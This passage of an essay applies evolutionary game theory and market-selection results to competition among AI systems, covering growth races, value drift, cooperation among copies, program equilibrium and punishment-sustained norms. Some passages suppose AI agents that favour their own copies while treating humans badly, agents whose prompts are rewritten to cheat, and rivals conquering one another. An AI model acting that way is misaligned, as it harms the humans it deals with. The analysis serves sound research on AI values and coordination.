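Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources and each earns 10% a year. Grower reinvests everything. Spender uses a tenth of its earnings on what it values, so it grows 9% a year. After $t$ years Spender's share of their combined resources is

$$\frac{1.09^{\,t}}{1.09^{\,t} + 1.10^{\,t}}$$

| Years | Spender's share | Spender's resources, as a multiple of its start |
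|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 5.6 |
| 50 | 39% | 74 |
| 100 | 29% | 5,500 |
| 200 | 14% | 31 million |
| 500 | 1% | 5 billion billion |

Like Careful, Spender keeps growing while its share shrinks. The smaller share matters only if Grower can harm Spender or if the two compete for something scarce.

The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on when expansion ends. If it ends after 50 years and each side can hold what it has, Spender keeps 39% for good and has also been spending for 50 years. If Spender were willing to wait, it could reinvest everything for those 50 years and keep half. The 1% in the last row requires five centuries of uninterrupted growth, which is hard to imagine in a single solar system. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses now, and energy use growing by 10% a year would reach that limit in about 320 years, when Spender would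 have about 5%.

How easy it is to defend matters just as much. Grower can conquer Spender after 76 years if an attacker needs twice the defender's resources to win, but has to wait about 500 years if it needs a hundred times as much, and growth may have stopped by then. One respondent to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easy in space at about 80%, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. But the most efficient large structures may also be the easiest to hit. Carlsmith was struck by how confident people are about this, given that nobody has ever fought a war between stars.

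### Patience and accurate beliefs in markets

Economists have studied a more orderly version of the contest between Spender and Grower. The market selection hypothesis is that traders with accurate beliefs take money from traders with inaccurate ones until only the accurate remain. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when this is true. They found that only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive in an economy where no one can gain without someone else losing.

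A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), gives the rule for a simple case in which the same kind of random event recurs in every period. Each trader $i$ has a survival index:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

The trader's patience, $\beta_i$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the trader gives to the next period compared with this one. The true probability of outcome $s$ is $\rho_s$, and $\rho^i_s$ is the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

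Patience can therefore make up for being wrong. Suppose the random event is a fair coin toss. Ann knows that the coin is fair and gives next year 95% of the weight of this year, so her index is −0.051. Bob thinks that heads comes up 60% of the time but gives next year 98% of the weight, so his index is −0.041. Because Bob's index is higher, he drives Ann out, and prices then settle at his mistaken odds.

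A trader's payoff function, which describes how much the trader gains from extra consumption, doesn't appear in the index. This supports strategy stealing less than it seems to, because the model has only one good, so traders cannot want different things. Their payoff functions mainly reflect different attitudes to risk. Patience, however, is a value in the ordinary sense, since it concerns how much the future matters compared with the present, and the theorem gives a precise case in which it determines who wins.

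Christiano had allowed that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he expected rivals who care more to gain only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even a one-time loss could be very large if people would, on reflection, have wanted to give the future more weight. An agent that sets aside a fixed part of its wealth for present pleasures falls behind once, but an impatient trader in Blume and Easley's model spends too large a fraction of its wealth in every period, so it keeps falling behind until it has almost nothing.

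The result depends on demanding conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. Everyone must honour contracts, and nobody can take another trader's wealth by force. Total resources must stay within a fixed limit or grow slowly, which fits poorly with a theory of rapid expansion. When markets are incomplete, Blume and Easley find that payoff functions can matter and the selection hypothesis fails. In one of their examples, an excessively optimistic trader comes to dominate by saving too much.

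Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, extended this work to the kinds of learning algorithms that now trade in real markets. Some agents are Bayesians, which start with a list of possible models of the market and shift weight towards the ones that predict best. Others are "no-regret" learners, which try to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Regret is the amount by which they fall short. A Bayesian with the true model on its list drives no-regret learners out of the market, even though their average regret shrinks towards zero. But if the list leaves out the true model, or if the Bayesian makes tiny random errors when it updates, the Bayesian vanishes instead. An agent survives only if its total regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's.

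Very small differences can therefore decide which agents survive, given enough time. The agents in this study all want to increase their wealth, so the market selects for accuracy about the events that determine payouts. An agent that is wrong about the chance of rain loses money to one that is right. No asset's payout depends on whether an agent is right about what is worth wanting, so markets of this kind do not similarly penalize agents that fail to reflect on their goals.

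### Whether competition will stop shaping values

People on effective altruism and AI alignment forums have argued for years about whether values and competition will "decouple", so that an agent's values no longer affect whether it wins. Those who expect this start from strategy stealing. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will notice that indulging its values now would reduce its influence later, so it will behave like its most competitive rival and act on its values afterwards. They also expect it to design successors that share its values exactly. Competition could then change which agents do the work without changing their goals, and the values that existed at that moment would shape the rest of the future.

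The main reply is that an agent that cares what its successors want has to check each new design before handing over power, while an agent that is happy for almost any successor to have power can skip the checks. This is Carlsmith's point about value drift, and it matters most while designs are changing quickly, because a completely new kind of mind is the hardest to check. Similarly, an agent that doubts the loyalty of its copies will make fewer of them, much as a country might hesitate to found colonies that could break away. Yet some colonies that broke away became very powerful and kept much of the parent country's culture. On this view, competition favours agents that require a moderate degree of faithfulness from their successors, because agents that require too little have descendants that no longer resemble them and agents that require too much fall behind.

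Believers in decoupling answer that designers could keep an AI's goals in a separate component and leave it unchanged while upgrading everything else. That would settle the matter, but nobody knows how to build such a system. Today's models don't have their goals in one identifiable place, and keeping a component labelled "goals" unchanged would not guarantee the same behaviour. A better argument is that digital minds could verify their copies, as Bostrom suggested, and would not have to die and be replaced every generation. This makes much more stable values possible, but it doesn't show that the agents with the most stable values would win.

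If competition keeps shaping values, it undermines one popular plan, in which AI competes ruthlessly on humanity's behalf and hands over the proceeds at the end. The AI would have to stay loyal through an enormous number of redesigns, while its rivals could adopt whatever changes worked. A paperclip maximiser, or any other agent that must preserve one exact goal, would have the same handicap. Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), is more hopeful about the values that would survive.

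*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler 2023) makes the most general case for continued selection. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so, all else equal, they should be more common among the agents that end up with the most territory. Buhler thinks this is trivially true and that the open question is how strong the effect is. Selection should be much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless someone fixes the civilisation's values early on. Buhler quotes Hanson's 1998 argument that, if there were no property rights in unclaimed places, colonists at a distant enough frontier would mainly value whatever kept them there.

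There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect. One commenter observed that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically so. Another pointed out that nothing travels faster than light, so a fanatically expansionist civilisation gains very little over a mildly expansionist one that can already travel at close to that speed. Buhler also accepts that Shulman's argument works for many values, because agents who hold them can expand first and pursue those values later.

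Concern about suffering could be a disadvantage, because the fastest way to expand might use minds that suffer or risk a terrible war with another civilisation. An agent that wants to prevent suffering has to slow down and deal with these dangers in advance, while an agent that cares only about creating happiness does not. Buhler therefore suspects that the most powerful civilisations would care little about suffering. A third commenter added that the outcome depends on how many routes lead to fully mature technology. An agent that refuses one route can take another if there are several, but it will never develop that technology if the only route requires something it will not do.

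For the second premise, whether a value can be acted on later seems to matter more than whether it is good or bad. Strategy stealing protects any goal that concerns only the final use of resources, whether that is happy lives or paperclips. It gives much less protection to values about how to treat people in the meantime, which include many of the values people most want AI to have, such as honesty and care for its present users.

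### Forbidding the winners

If some value systems would win and no agreement can restrain them, the obvious remedy is to limit the competition. Governments could forbid anyone to create AI with locust-like values, or limit expansion, reproduction and military power. The extreme version is Bostrom's singleton, which could tax or ban unwanted variants. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such control, and he finds the idea frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Such an authority has to act while its targets are still weak, which may well be before they have harmed anyone.

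The authority might also fail. It would have to foresee which values were dangerous and keep control through every later change in technology. The officials and AI systems inside it would still compete for position, so selection for a love of power could continue in the one institution that nobody else was strong enough to resist. People who support strong central control also tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one that protects incumbents, as the old guilds did, and ends experiment and learning.

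How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on how bad unrestricted competition would be. Carlsmith allows that a locust-like world could have some value. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is more doubtful that kindness to the weak would survive, and he thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is high enough that nobody should leave competition unrestricted. The respondent who thought defence was probably easy expected unrestrained locust-like agents to reduce the future's value by only about a fifth, which would justify much milder measures.

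A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed banning only locust-like value systems. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the other failures of strategy stealing were minor. Such a rule would be less oppressive than general control, but inspectors would have to recognise locust-like values early. Strategy stealing makes that difficult because a patient Eudaimonian and a Locust behave in almost the same way while resources are still unclaimed. Inspectors who could see only behaviour would have to ban both or neither.

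## When cooperative preferences outcompete selfish ones

An agent choosing a business partner, like an inspector looking for Locusts, may see only behaviour. How well agents can see their partners' values strongly affects which values spread, which bears on the third premise, that selection favours particular values. Economists have studied this question since the early 1990s, mostly with people in mind, and have found conditions under which cooperative preferences beat selfish ones.

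### How an unselfish preference can pay

In the games so far, each type always took the same action. In the indirect evolutionary approach, each type has a preference instead. Agents choose whatever they prefer, given what they expect others to do, but a preference spreads according to the material payoffs its holders receive, such as money or computing power. An agent that wants something other than its own payoff need not fall behind. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who pioneered the approach, showed this in 1992 with a two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

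Suppose a client can pay an AI agent in advance for a job or walk away. If the client walks away, each gets 1. If the client pays and the agent does the job, each gets 3. If the agent takes the money and does nothing, it gets 5 and the client gets 0. A client who can see that an agent cares only about its own payoff walks away, so that agent gets 1. If the client can see that an agent dislikes cheating enough to give up the extra 2, the client pays and that agent gets 3. Its dislike of cheating works as a commitment because the client acts on it before the agent chooses whether to do the job.

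If clients cannot see agents' preferences, they pay only when more than a third of agents are honest. Honest agents and cheats then get the same jobs, but cheats earn 5 from each job and honest agents earn 3. The honest share therefore falls to a third, clients stop paying, and everyone earns 1.

A visible preference can give its holder an advantage even if it is unkind. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found an advantage for players who retaliate even when the damage is already done. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which spite has the advantage. Two people fish in one lake, and the harder one works, the less the other catches per hour. If both maximise their own payoff, each puts in an effort of 4 and earns 16. A spiteful fisher, who counts half of the other's earnings as a loss,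 puts in about 4.5. The other anticipates this and cuts back to about 3.9. The spiteful fisher now earns 16.02 and the other 14.98, so spite spreads when it is rare, although two spiteful fishers earn only 14.8 each. Where one agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, some altruism is advantageous by the same reasoning.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, look for results that hold across many games. They assume a very large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game with a limited number of actions. Newcomers may have any preferences about the outcomes. The probability that an agent sees its opponent's preferences can be anything from zero to one.

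When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma between AI firms, this rules out a population in which everyone cuts spending and earns 1, because everyone could earn 3. A few newcomers could enter that population and lose nothing by treating the incumbents just as the incumbents treat one another, then gain by cooperating whenever they recognise their own kind. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everyone cuts. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching alone, is also stable. A population of guarded negotiators can therefore stay guarded, even though everyone would do better if all were candid. Dekel and colleagues found that such wasteful equilibria may become unstable if preferences are even slightly observable.

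The efficiency result differs from the spiteful fisher result because the two models allow different newcomers. In the lake model, newcomers differ only in how much weight they give to the other fisher's earnings, so none can cooperate with its own kind and compete with everyone else. Developers can write almost any rule into a prompt, so the efficiency model's wider range of newcomers is more realistic for AI. But the efficiency result only describes what a stable outcome must look like, and a population may never reach one.

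### Homo moralis

Cooperation can also survive among agents that cannot see each other's preferences at all, provided they don't meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but allowed for assortment. They found that selection favours an agent that maximises

$$U(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the material payoff from playing $x$ against someone who plays $y$. The first term is the agent's payoff given what the other side actually does. The second is the payoff it would get if the other side made the same choice as the agent. The weight $k$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. An agent with $k = 0$ is selfish, and one with $k = 1$ follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as you could want everyone to act.

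To see why selection favours this mixture, suppose that nearly everyone plays $x$ and a few newcomers play $y$. Let $r$ be the degree of assortment, defined as a newcomer's chance of meeting another newcomer minus an incumbent's chance of meeting one. While newcomers are very rare, incumbents almost never meet them, so $r$ is simply the chance that a newcomer meets its own kind. Incumbents earn $\pi(x,x)$, and they hold their ground if, for every alternative $y$,

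$$\pi(x,x) > (1-r)\,\pi(y,x) + r\,\pi(y,y)$$

The right-hand side is what newcomers earn. It is also the value of $U$ for an agent with $k = r$ that plays $y$ when others play $x$, and the left-hand side is the value of $U$ when that agent plays $x$ instead. The two conditions are therefore the same. An agent whose morality $k$ equals the degree of assortment $r$ follows its own preferences and chooses the behaviour that no rare newcomer can improve on.

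In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent restricted to pure actions, meaning that it cannot randomise, compares these values:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The other cooperates** | 3 | 5 − 4k | k is at least 1/2 |
| **The other defects** | 3k | 1 | k is at least 1/3 |

Universal cooperation therefore needs a $k$ of at least 1/2. In the second row, where $k$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, so neither behaviour is stable when everyone adopts it. If agents can randomise, full cooperation needs a $k$ of 2/3, and when $k$ is 1/2 they cooperate two thirds of the time.

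The theorem covers only symmetric interactions between two agents in a very large population, and its proof of stability requires the favoured behaviour to be the only best choice. It also shows that homo moralis is stable only against newcomers who behave differently. An agent that behaves the same way out of habit or fear earns the same payoff and can enter the population by chance, so selection here determines behaviour but not motives. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) adds that, if payoffs are sums of money, homo moralis cares only about outcomes and so cannot explain several patterns found in experiments with people.

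Someone who is "moral" in this sense can also do less good for others than a selfish person would. In the working version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) describe a country where everyone always takes the first of two actions. Under one set of payoffs, when two citizens meet, each earns 0.5. A selfish visitor takes the second action, which earns the visitor 1 and happens to give the citizen 2. A fully Kantian visitor mixes the two actions in the proportions that would be best if everyone did the same, which gives the citizen only 1.1 on average.

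### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton argued that genes for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads if relatedness $r$ times the benefit $b$ to the recipient exceeds the cost $c$ to the helper. Homo moralis follows the same rule. Helping lowers the selfish part of $U$ by $(1-k)c$ and raises the moral part by $k(b-c)$, because in the moral part both sides help. The total change is $kb - c$, so the agent helps when $kb > c$. Selection sets $k$ equal to $r$, which gives $rb > c$.

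Relatedness is only one source of assortment. Alger and Weibull calculate that $r$ is 1/2 for full siblings who take their values from their parents and 1/4 for half-siblings. They apply the same algebra to business schools that teach different values. If 30% of graduates form partnerships with a former schoolmate and the rest with a random graduate, $r$ is 0.3.

### When copies meet copies

Copies of an AI model can be more alike than any siblings. Suppose many companies each use one model for purchasing, stock control and accounts. If each agent has 60% of its interactions with other agents in its own company and the rest with random outsiders, then $r$ is 0.6, which is high enough for cooperation in the table above.

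Market share alone does not have this effect. If a model has 90% of the market and agents meet at random, its copies and its rivals both meet a copy 90% of the time. Being a copy therefore makes no difference to whom an agent meets, so $r$ is zero.

Who introduces a change also matters. If a developer updates a whole fleet at once, agents with the new values mostly deal with one another, so they bear the results of their own conduct. If a single employee rewrites one agent's prompt to make it cheat, that agent deals only with unmodified agents. It does well, so others copy the prompt, and cheating can spread through a fleet that began as identical copies.

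Cooperation among copies would not necessarily extend to people either. Alger and Weibull expect the same individual to be moral within the family and selfish in an anonymous market, because selection sets the degree of morality separately for each kind of interaction. AI agents that work mostly with copies of themselves and meet humans as strangers could come to treat each other well and humans badly, which few people would endorse.

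When agents can choose their partners, they can create assortment themselves. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) studies "parochial efficient" types, which cooperate fully with their own kind. When preferences are visible, two such agents that are doing badly can leave their partners for each other and agree on a fair and efficient arrangement. These types also prevail when preferences are hidden, because agents carry visible labels and reveal more about themselves through the new matches they join and how they behave in them. In every stable outcome, agents deal only with others that have the same label. This sorting supports cooperation within each group but gives agents little reason to care about those outside it.

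### Reading the other side's code

Software can be observed in ways that people never could be. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once on their behalf, where each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even without goodwill or repeated dealings.

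Tennenholtz's second theorem is less comforting, because it implies that full observability can make lopsided bargains as enforceable as fair ones. Programs of this kind can sustain any combination of payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In this prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1. One player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only a third of the time, which gives the first an average of 1 and the second about 4.3. If both submit a program that prescribes this and defects against any other text, the exploited player cannot gain by submitting a different program.

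The identical-text rule is also brittle, because two agents willing to cooperate will defect if one program has an extra comma. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since studied programs that simulate each other instead of comparing text. Large AI models pose a harder problem, because people cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and an operator can give a private prompt to a model whose weights everyone has inspected.

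In practice, an agent is more likely to see a description of its counterpart than the counterpart's code. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card does not certify how the agent will behave, and a displayed value system is a commitment only if displaying it makes it hard to act on a different one. If cheats can freely publish an honest agent's specification, clients can no more tell them apart from honest agents than if they could see nothing. Clients would still pay if enough of the agents publishing that specification were honest, and their payments would help the cheats spread.

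### How moral AI could destroy its own market

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask what happens when the commitment is genuine. In their model, the preferences of the people who choose between AI systems evolve. People meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get 3 points of extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6 and cheating a cooperator at 5. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. A conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate, so if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1.

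Now each person picks an AI to act for them, and the other side can see which one. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can also cheat. Selfish people always choose the unconstrained AI, because the moral one would stop them from cheating. Conditional cooperators can benefit from choosing the moral AI, because other conditional cooperators see that it cannot cheat and so cooperate with it. But selfish people see this too and exploit it. Once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, the benefit outweighs the harm for at least some of them.

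If conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them adopt the moral AI. In material terms, conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1. Both groups are better off than when everyone earned 1, but selfish people have gained more because they collect 5 each time they meet someone who uses the moral AI.

Ao and Wu assume that people adjust their choices quickly, while preferences shift slowly towards whichever type earns more. Only material payoffs count, so the extra satisfaction conditional cooperators get from cooperating does not help them spread. Their share falls from 40% towards a sixth. As it falls, fewer people want the moral AI, until nobody uses it and the period of cooperation ends with everyone defecting again. Without the moral AI, both types would have earned 1, so the share would have stayed at 40%.

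Hendrycks also expected constrained AI to lose, arguing that having fewer options is a handicap. In this model, people want the moral AI because it has fewer options, and its success then shrinks the group of people who want it.

Small imperfections do not remove the effect. If each person has only a 50% chance of seeing the other's AI, the moral AI is less useful, so people abandon it sooner and conditional cooperators fall to a third instead of a sixth. If the AI is visible but its constraint fails 20% of the time, its users sometimes get to cheat, so they keep using it for longer and conditional cooperators fall to a seventh.

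The result changes more if people can refuse to deal with each other. Suppose refusing gives a higher payoff than being cheated but a lower one than mutual cooperation. Then in one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise have no partners. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. But the model also has equilibria in which selfish people keep their advantage, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

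The erosion may be too slow to matter. Human preferences usually change over years or generations, while companies replace AI models every few months, so the moral AI could be very different long before its users' descendants had become more selfish. In the model, people also choose between only two AI systems, and the moral one is unusually trusting because it cooperates with anybody. Punishing cheats, or a constitution that forbids trade with them, might protect its users.

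Tennenholtz's program would protect them as well. An AI that cooperates only with copies of itself cannot be exploited by defectors, and even selfish people would want it once enough others used it. But it would defect against the trusting moral AI and against any person who came to the deal without an AI.

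## Norms held in place by punishment

Tennenholtz's programs can enforce a lopsided bargain because each can read the other's code. Agents that cannot read each other's code can also enforce one if they expect to meet again, because each can base its future treatment of the other on what the other does now. The threat of later punishment can also sustain norms that benefit nobody.

### Threats in repeated games

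In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI firms, both cut spending on users' long-term good if they play only once. Suppose instead that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each firm spends until the other cuts, then cuts forever. A firm that keeps spending earns 3 in every round, and a firm that cuts earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. Weighting each round by the chance that it happens, spending is at least as profitable when

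$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta$$

which is true if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. The threat is believable because, once both firms are cutting, neither gains by going back to spending alone.

Now suppose the firms also expect a long report from each other in every round. The report costs 1.5 to write and nobody reads it, so each firm earns 1.5 a round instead of 3. If either firm cuts or skips the report, both cut forever. A firm that breaks the arrangement does best to cut and skip the report at the same time, which again earns it 5 once and 1 a round afterwards. With 1.5 in place of 3, the condition requires $\delta$ to be at least 7/8. The firms must therefore expect at least eight rounds on average instead of two, but if they do, neither will be the first to drop the report.

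The folk theorem generalises this example. If players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, they can sustain almost any average payoffs the game allows. The lower limit is the same as for Tennenholtz's programs, which here is 1. Repetition can therefore sustain decent conduct, but also many other kinds of behaviour.

### "Or anything else"

A threat to stop cooperating works badly in a large group because it hurts everyone, not just the offender. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) studies punishment aimed only at offenders. In the first case it considers, punishers gain enough from other people's cooperation to make up for what they lose by enforcing it. They can spread, but they remain a modest share of the group because others benefit without punishing. In the second case, punishers also punish anyone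 who fails to punish. If the penalties are large enough, a group in which everyone complies and punishes is stable, whatever the norm requires.

The reason is easiest to see in a later model from Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*. In a group of $N$, complying with a norm costs $C$ and produces a benefit that everyone shares equally, including those who don't comply. A fraction $p$ of the group are punishers, and each takes $d$ from every offender. People who mean to comply or punish fail by mistake with a small probability $e$. Complying then pays if

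$$N\,p\,(1-e)\,d > C$$

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, and the right-hand side is what an individual gives up by complying. The benefit to the group cancels out because offenders receive it too, so the condition is the same whether the norm helps everyone, does nothing or causes harm.

Suppose 20 purchasing agents on a trading platform attach a certificate to every order. The certificate costs 3 to produce and nobody uses it. When an agent omits the certificate, the others refuse that agent some business, and each refusal costs the offender 1 and the refuser 0.2. With a mistake rate of 1%, an offender saves 3 but loses 19.8. All the agents would be better off without certificates, but none gains by dropping them alone. An agent would still do better by complying if only four of the 20 punished.

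*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) objects that real people may not punish cooperators for failing to punish. The claim that punishment can sustain "anything else" depends on the assumption that they do. People who punish only when they profit from the behaviour they enforce have no reason to enforce a useless certificate. Software agents are less likely to avoid useless norms this way, since an operator can write "refuse anyone who deals with offenders" into a prompt whether or not the agent gains from it.

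### Who punishes those who don't punish?

An agent that attaches its certificates but never refuses business earns slightly more than one that sometimes refuses. Economists and biologists call this agent a second-order free rider. If others copy it for the extra earnings, punishment disappears, and then compliance does too. Punishing the free riders only recreates the problem one level up, because that punishment also has a cost.

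Some theorists assume that punishment goes on through infinitely many levels, which Henrich and Boyd regard as something like a mathematical trick. Others assume that a state does the punishing, which doesn't explain how norms last where there is no state. Henrich and Boyd propose that people copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. In their model, $\alpha$ is the weight on copying common behaviour, and the remaining weight is on copying whoever earns most. Since almost everyone complies, punishers rarely need to punish and lose little by doing so, and a very small $\alpha$ can outweigh that loss. The table applies their formulas to the certificate example.

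| What must stay common | Cost per round when nearly everyone complies and punishes | Conformity ($\alpha$) needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complying, with no punishment | 3 | over 50% |
| Punishing those who don't comply | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Punishing those who fail to do that | 0.008 | 0.04% |
| Punishing at one level higher still | 0.0016 | 0.008% |

Each level of punishment needs less conformity than the one below it because it is used only after one more mistake. So even very weak conformity will keep punishment common at some level. Agents then punish at the level below to avoid being punished themselves, and so on down to the certificate itself. Conformity can also make up for a penalty that is too small. If the expected penalty is only 80% of what an agent loses by complying, an $\alpha$ of about 17% is enough to sustain compliance. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay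 more tax than fear of the penalties would explain.

AI agents could need even less conformity than people. The amount needed falls in proportion to the burden on the punisher, and blocking an offender automatically imposes almost none. Operators who adopt the most common settings would supply the conformity, even if no agent preferred to conform.

Reputation can also make punishing worthwhile, if others stop helping those who fail to punish. But *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that tracking everyone's reputation becomes much harder as groups grow. In a group of ten, members need 90 opinions of one another, and in a group of 1,000 they need nearly a million. A shared database would remove most of that burden for AI agents, but whoever ran it could decide which norms the agents enforced.

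These answers explain how punishment lasts once it is common, but not how it starts. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a group where nobody complies or punishes is also stable, and they rely on competition between groups to determine which of the two outcomes prevails. A lone punisher bears the burden of confronting everybody. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles avoid this problem by having punishers act only when enough others will join them.

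People can learn to coordinate punishment. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play ten rounds of a game in which each could contribute money to a common fund or keep it. The students could send messages and punish those who kept the money, and punishment worked better when more of them joined in. Each group either left written advice for the next or had some members stay on. Successive groups became better at coordinating their punishment.

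Other evidence suggests that people don't punish mainly to uphold norms. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested that theory against the rival theory that people punish to get more out of their own dealings. Whenever the two theories made different predictions, the subjects' behaviour fitted the rival. If this is generally true, few people should volunteer to enforce a norm that benefits nobody, and Boyd and Richerson's result applies better to institutions and programmed agents than to ordinary people acting on their own.

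### Why the safer convention outlasts the better one

Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, so we can't infer from a norm's stability what it requires or whether it does any good. But some stable conventions last much longer than others when agents keep making mistakes, and two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* showed how to work out which ones.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked what happens if mistakes can occur in every period, not just once as in the test for evolutionary stability. The population usually corrects them, but occasionally enough happen together to push it from one equilibrium to another. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who know only part of what others have done, choose the best reply to it and sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population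 typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, called the stochastically stable equilibrium. It is the one that takes the most simultaneous mistakes to leave.

The stag hunt shows why a stable norm need not be the best one. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

For AI firms, hunting stag might mean publishing their safety failures, which benefits all of them if everyone does it but hurts a firm that does it alone. If a fraction $x$ of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns $4x$ on average and a hare hunter always earns 3, so hunting stag is the better choice only if more than 75% of the others do it. The conventions of all hunting stag and all hunting hare are both evolutionarily stable, but everyone prefers the first.

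In a group of 20 who all hunt stag, five mistakes in the same round are enough to end the convention, because each remaining stag hunter then has only 14 stag hunters among the 19 others and earns 2.9 on average, less than a hare is worth. If all 20 hunt hare, it takes 15 mistakes before the rest would do better to switch. If each hunter errs independently in 1% of rounds, five or more err together about once in 730,000 rounds, and 15 or more about once in 7 × 10²⁵ rounds. In the long run, the group therefore hunts hare almost all the time, although everyone would earn a third more from stag.

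Hare wins because it yields 3 whatever anyone else does. If hunting hare yielded nothing when the other player hunted stag, stag would be the better choice whenever more than three sevenths of the others hunted it, and the better convention would last longer. Insurance could also reverse the result. If lone stag hunters received a little over 2, stag would be the better choice even with slightly less than half the population hunting it, and it would prevail in the long run.

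Penalties can make a useless norm safe in this sense. In the certificate example, 17 of the 20 agents would have to stop punishing at the same time before an agent would gain by leaving out the certificate. In the long run, noise therefore favours conventions that are safe to follow over those that are best for the group, and a harsh enough penalty can make almost any convention the safe one.

### How long the long run is

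A long-run result is of little use if reaching it takes too long. The time required depends heavily on the number of independent decision-makers, as the same stag hunt shows with a 1% error rate.

| Decision-makers | Enough err at once to end stag hunting | Enough err at once to end hare hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | once in 25 rounds | once in 250,000 rounds |
| 20 | once in 730,000 rounds | once in about 10²⁶ rounds |
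| 200 | once in about 10⁵³ rounds | practically never |

Among 200 decision-makers, whichever convention starts is almost certain to remain, but among four, a single mistake can end stag hunting. The number of companies that set the values of leading AI systems is closer to four than to 200, so a good convention among them could be fragile even if they all prefer it.

The wait also depends on how fast agents interact. At one round a day, 730,000 rounds take 2,000 years, but at one a second they take eight and a half days. Fast copying can shorten the wait further, because mistakes no longer have to coincide if agents copy one before anyone corrects it. A convention can also spread much sooner when agents deal mainly with a few neighbours, because it then takes only enough mistakes to establish it in one neighbourhood, and it can spread from there in small steps.

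AI agents often run on the same model, so their errors may not be independent. If all 20 hunters misread the same instruction in 1% of rounds, each misreading switches the whole group from stag to hare or from hare to stag. Neither convention is then more stable than the other, and the group spends about half its time in each.

Central updates have a similar effect, but they are deliberate rather than rare accidents. A company that controls 80% of the agents can move the whole population to stag by changing one setting. A company that controls 30% cannot do this, but it can end stag hunting whenever it likes. Destroying a good but risky convention therefore takes a much smaller share of the agents than creating one. Companies that act together could still create such a convention, provided each trusts the others to switch at the same moment.

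### Conventions among language models

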